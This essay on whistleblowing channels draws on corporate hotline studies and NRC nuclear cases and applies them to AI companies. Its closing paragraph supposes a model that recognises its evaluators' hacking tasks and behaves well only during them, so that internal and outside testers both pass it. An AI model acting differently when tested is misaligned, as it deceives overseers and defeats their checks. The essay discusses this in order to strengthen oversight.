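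Encouraging people to report need not lower the quality of reports. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the US government and keep part of any money recovered. Court decisions that strengthened the financial incentive led to more lawsuits, and the government chose to join a larger share of them. That share should have fallen if the extra suits had been mostly worthless. However, investigations took longer. Filing a lawsuit requires much more effort than filling in an online form, so an AI office with an easy form shouldn't expect reports of the same quality.

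### What companies' hotline records show

The largest study of internal reports is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They analysed nearly two million reports employees made inside more than 1,000 listed American companies. The reports covered accounting, harassment, business integrity, workplace safety and theft. The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotline systems, and did not include names or the text of the reports.

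One might expect companies with more reports to be in more trouble. The professors found the opposite, according to their own account of an earlier version of the study, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). They compared companies by how actively employees used the system, measured partly by the number of reports. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the step from an average company to one that is more active than five in six others, went with these differences:

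| Period | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

The direction of the result is fairly persuasive, because companies with worse problems should have both more reports and more lawsuits, which would push the figures the other way. The professors argue that reports let managers deal with trouble before it reaches a court. But good managers might encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for unrelated reasons, and the study can't rule this out. The more active companies were also older and more profitable, and some had better corporate governance.

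Stubben and Welch found no evidence that companies with more active internal systems had more reports to regulators. That should reassure executives who think that inviting complaints will lead employees to take them outside the company. The finding doesn't suggest that internal systems kept complaints away from regulators, either. Staff at all these companies could also go to a regulator, so the study can't show how well internal channels would work alone.

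Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the dangers that matter most at an AI company. A hotline that prevented one disaster in twenty years would hardly change the average, and a reckless release that happened to cause no accident would produce no lawsuit.

*Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020), a Harvard Business Review article, explains that second-hand reports were more useful than first-hand ones in preventing lawsuits and fines, because people tend to report their own minor troubles first-hand and other people's serious misconduct second-hand. Reports with few details were also valuable, since some employees want to see who answers before saying more. An AI company would therefore be making a mistake if it dismissed an engineer's report that another team had shortened a test because the engineer had only heard about it, though the company should find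 the test log before doing anything drastic.

According to NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, many executives told professors that their goal was to have no whistleblower reports. A company can easily achieve this by not telling staff about its hotline. NAVEX earns more when companies take hotlines seriously, but this point doesn't depend on its data. An AI company's announcement that it received no safety concerns last year is therefore very weak evidence that it is safe.

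### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker's findings are much bleaker. Half of the 30 whistleblowers they studied first reported their concerns internally, but few ended there. Between 57% and 67% faced retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal, and about half suffered damage to their careers. The retaliation figure is a range because news stories and interviews left some cases unclear. At least 12 of the 30 had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

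The sample can't show that internal channels usually fail or that people who use them usually suffer. The researchers drew their cases at random, but from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. If an engineer reports a flaw and her manager thanks her and fixes it, she doesn't make the news or appear on such a list.

Suppose 1,000 employees each report a danger to their managers, who deal properly with 950 of the reports. The other 50 employees go to outsiders, and five of their cases become famous. Someone who studied only those five cases would find that the internal channel had failed every time, although it had worked in 95% of all cases.

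The lists could also understate retaliation, because they leave out people whose employers punished them quietly and who then gave up. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they have only successful cases, though their sample includes Lochridge, whose complaint never stopped a dive. The shift from internal to external recipients, which an earlier study also found, is more believable than the percentages.

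At least two thirds of the cases in the sample involved organisations that had already been the subject of whistleblowing, which counts against outside recourse as a deterrent because earlier exposure had not prevented another scandal. But most of these organisations had more than 10,000 employees, and any employer of that size will probably have had a whistleblower at some point. The researchers also didn't compare how people fared when they reported internally first with how they fared when they went outside first, which an employee choosing between the two would most want to know.

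### How nuclear plants combine the two

Nuclear power has combined internal and external channels for decades. Workers and contractors at American plants can send an *allegation*, a claim that something is wrong, directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The agency has separate procedures for dissent by its own staff. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, the inspectors who investigate an allegation don't learn who made it, and the agency aims to resolve each one within 180 days.

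The NRC also wants the internal channel to work. Its 1996 policy describes the agency as a "safety valve" and not a substitute for raising concerns at the plant. The agency expects companies to maintain a *safety-conscious work environment*, where nobody is afraid to take a problem to a manager or to the regulator. It suggests that companies offer at least one route around the normal chain of command, such as an ombudsman, and that an employee who alleges retaliation could keep her pay and benefits while someone reviews the dispute, if both sides agree.

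These are mostly expectations rather than requirements. In guidance from 2005, the NRC wrote that it expects companies to maintain such an environment "although not required by regulation". Retaliation is illegal and can lead to civil and criminal penalties, but a company doesn't break any rule just because its employees fear retaliation.

The agency looks for that fear partly by counting the allegations it receives from each plant's workers, because an unusually high number may mean they have stopped trusting their managers. In 2024 the median reactor site produced three allegations from workers, contractors and anonymous sources. The NRC examines a site more closely if its number exceeds a set multiple of the median, and the multiple depends on the site's size. Stubben and Welch, by contrast, treat a high number of reports inside a company as a possible good sign.

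#### Saint Lucie and Palisades

At the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, such allegations rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024. An NRC team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department, which runs the reactors. According to the agency's report for that year, senior managers' behaviour had created a "chilled" environment, and most operators would not take nuclear safety concerns to their bosses. Inspectors returned in December and again in March 2025, when they found no new problems.

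The number of allegations then fell to three in 2025 and two in the first nine months of 2026, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026). Outside pressure may have repaired the internal channel. Workers may instead have given up on both channels, although the interviews in March make that less likely. The outside channel did not help everyone who used it. The NRC closed all of that year's retaliation complaints from Saint Lucie without substantiating any, and a third of those who had complained decided not to continue.

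Palisades, in Michigan, is a more recent and less settled case. Its owner, Holtec, is trying to restart the closed reactor. Allegations from the site rose from one in 2023 to three in 2024, eight in 2025 and 12 by September 2026. Inspectors spent part of the summer there, and on 13 October the NRC (2026) told Holtec in a public letter that employees in the supply chain and quality assurance departments were hesitant to raise safety concerns through all the available routes because they feared retaliation.

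Most other staff felt free to speak, and the inspectors found no violations. But they found that Palisades' leaders had had chances to notice the trouble in its own records, including those of its employee concerns programme. The steps those leaders took had not worked. The internal channel had therefore identified the problem without solving it, and the outside regulator could use the internal records to show this.

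The NRC asked Holtec to tell its workforce about the letter and to have independent specialists evaluate the site, with a plan due within 30 days. The agency did not delay the restart and wrote that other safeguards, such as independent checks of work, kept the plant safe. By 30 November Holtec had loaded the fuel and reassembled the reactor head, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

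One can defend this as proportionate, since nobody had found an unsafe component. But finding them is quality assurance's job, and frightened inspectors may find fewer. An AI company in the same position would be going ahead with a launch while its evaluators were afraid to report a bad result. It would be reasonable to ask for at least some private interviews with the evaluators before the launch.

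The arrangement also depends on a regulator that is willing to be unpopular. In a September 2026 letter, senators on the Appropriations Committee questioned whether the NRC had properly assessed how its rule changes would affect independent oversight.

#### Davis-Besse

Internal and external channels can fail together. The NRC (2002) reported that on 5 March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a cavity in the top of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through cracks and left boric acid, which had eaten into steel more than six inches thick. The trade magazine EHS Today reported that the leak had gone unchecked for over four years.

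People at both the plant and the NRC had seen signs of the problem. NRC reviewers wrote in working notes that August (NRC, 2002) that one of the agency's resident inspectors had seen an internal plant report about boric acid on the reactor head. They wrote that someone had known about the acid and not inspected it, and that the agency had apparently not followed up the plant's problem reports from 1996 and 1998. According to the notes, the NRC had not considered boric acid build-up a safety issue.

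The official inquiry concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, it blamed the owner for giving safety problems too little attention, the NRC for not putting together information it already had, and both, along with the wider industry, for not learning from earlier incidents. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, writes that NRC staff had prepared an order to shut the plant for inspection. After the owner objected, the agency shelved the order and let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. The owner had wanted to run it until the end of March, so the staff's concern still brought the inspection forward by about six weeks.

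The reactor stayed shut while its owner replaced the damaged head and reviewed safety at the plant. The NRC also kept watching how the company treated employees' concerns, and was not satisfied until 2009 that the company had dealt with the organisational problems behind the incident. The notes concern inspectors who overlooked records, not workers who came forward, so they can't show whether a formal allegation would have succeeded. But an inspector who thought boric acid was harmless would probably have marked such an allegation unsubstantiated.

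Two channels give much better protection when they miss different dangers. Suppose each misses 20% of real dangers. Only 4% get past both if their errors are independent, but the full 20% do if both miss the same ones, so the second channel adds nothing. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, for example, the operator and the regulator shared a mistaken belief about boric acid.

If an AI company and its outside auditor rely on the same set of hacking tasks, and the model has learned to recognise those tasks and behave well during them, both will tell an engineer who doubts the results that the model passed. She needs someone outside the company who can run a different test.
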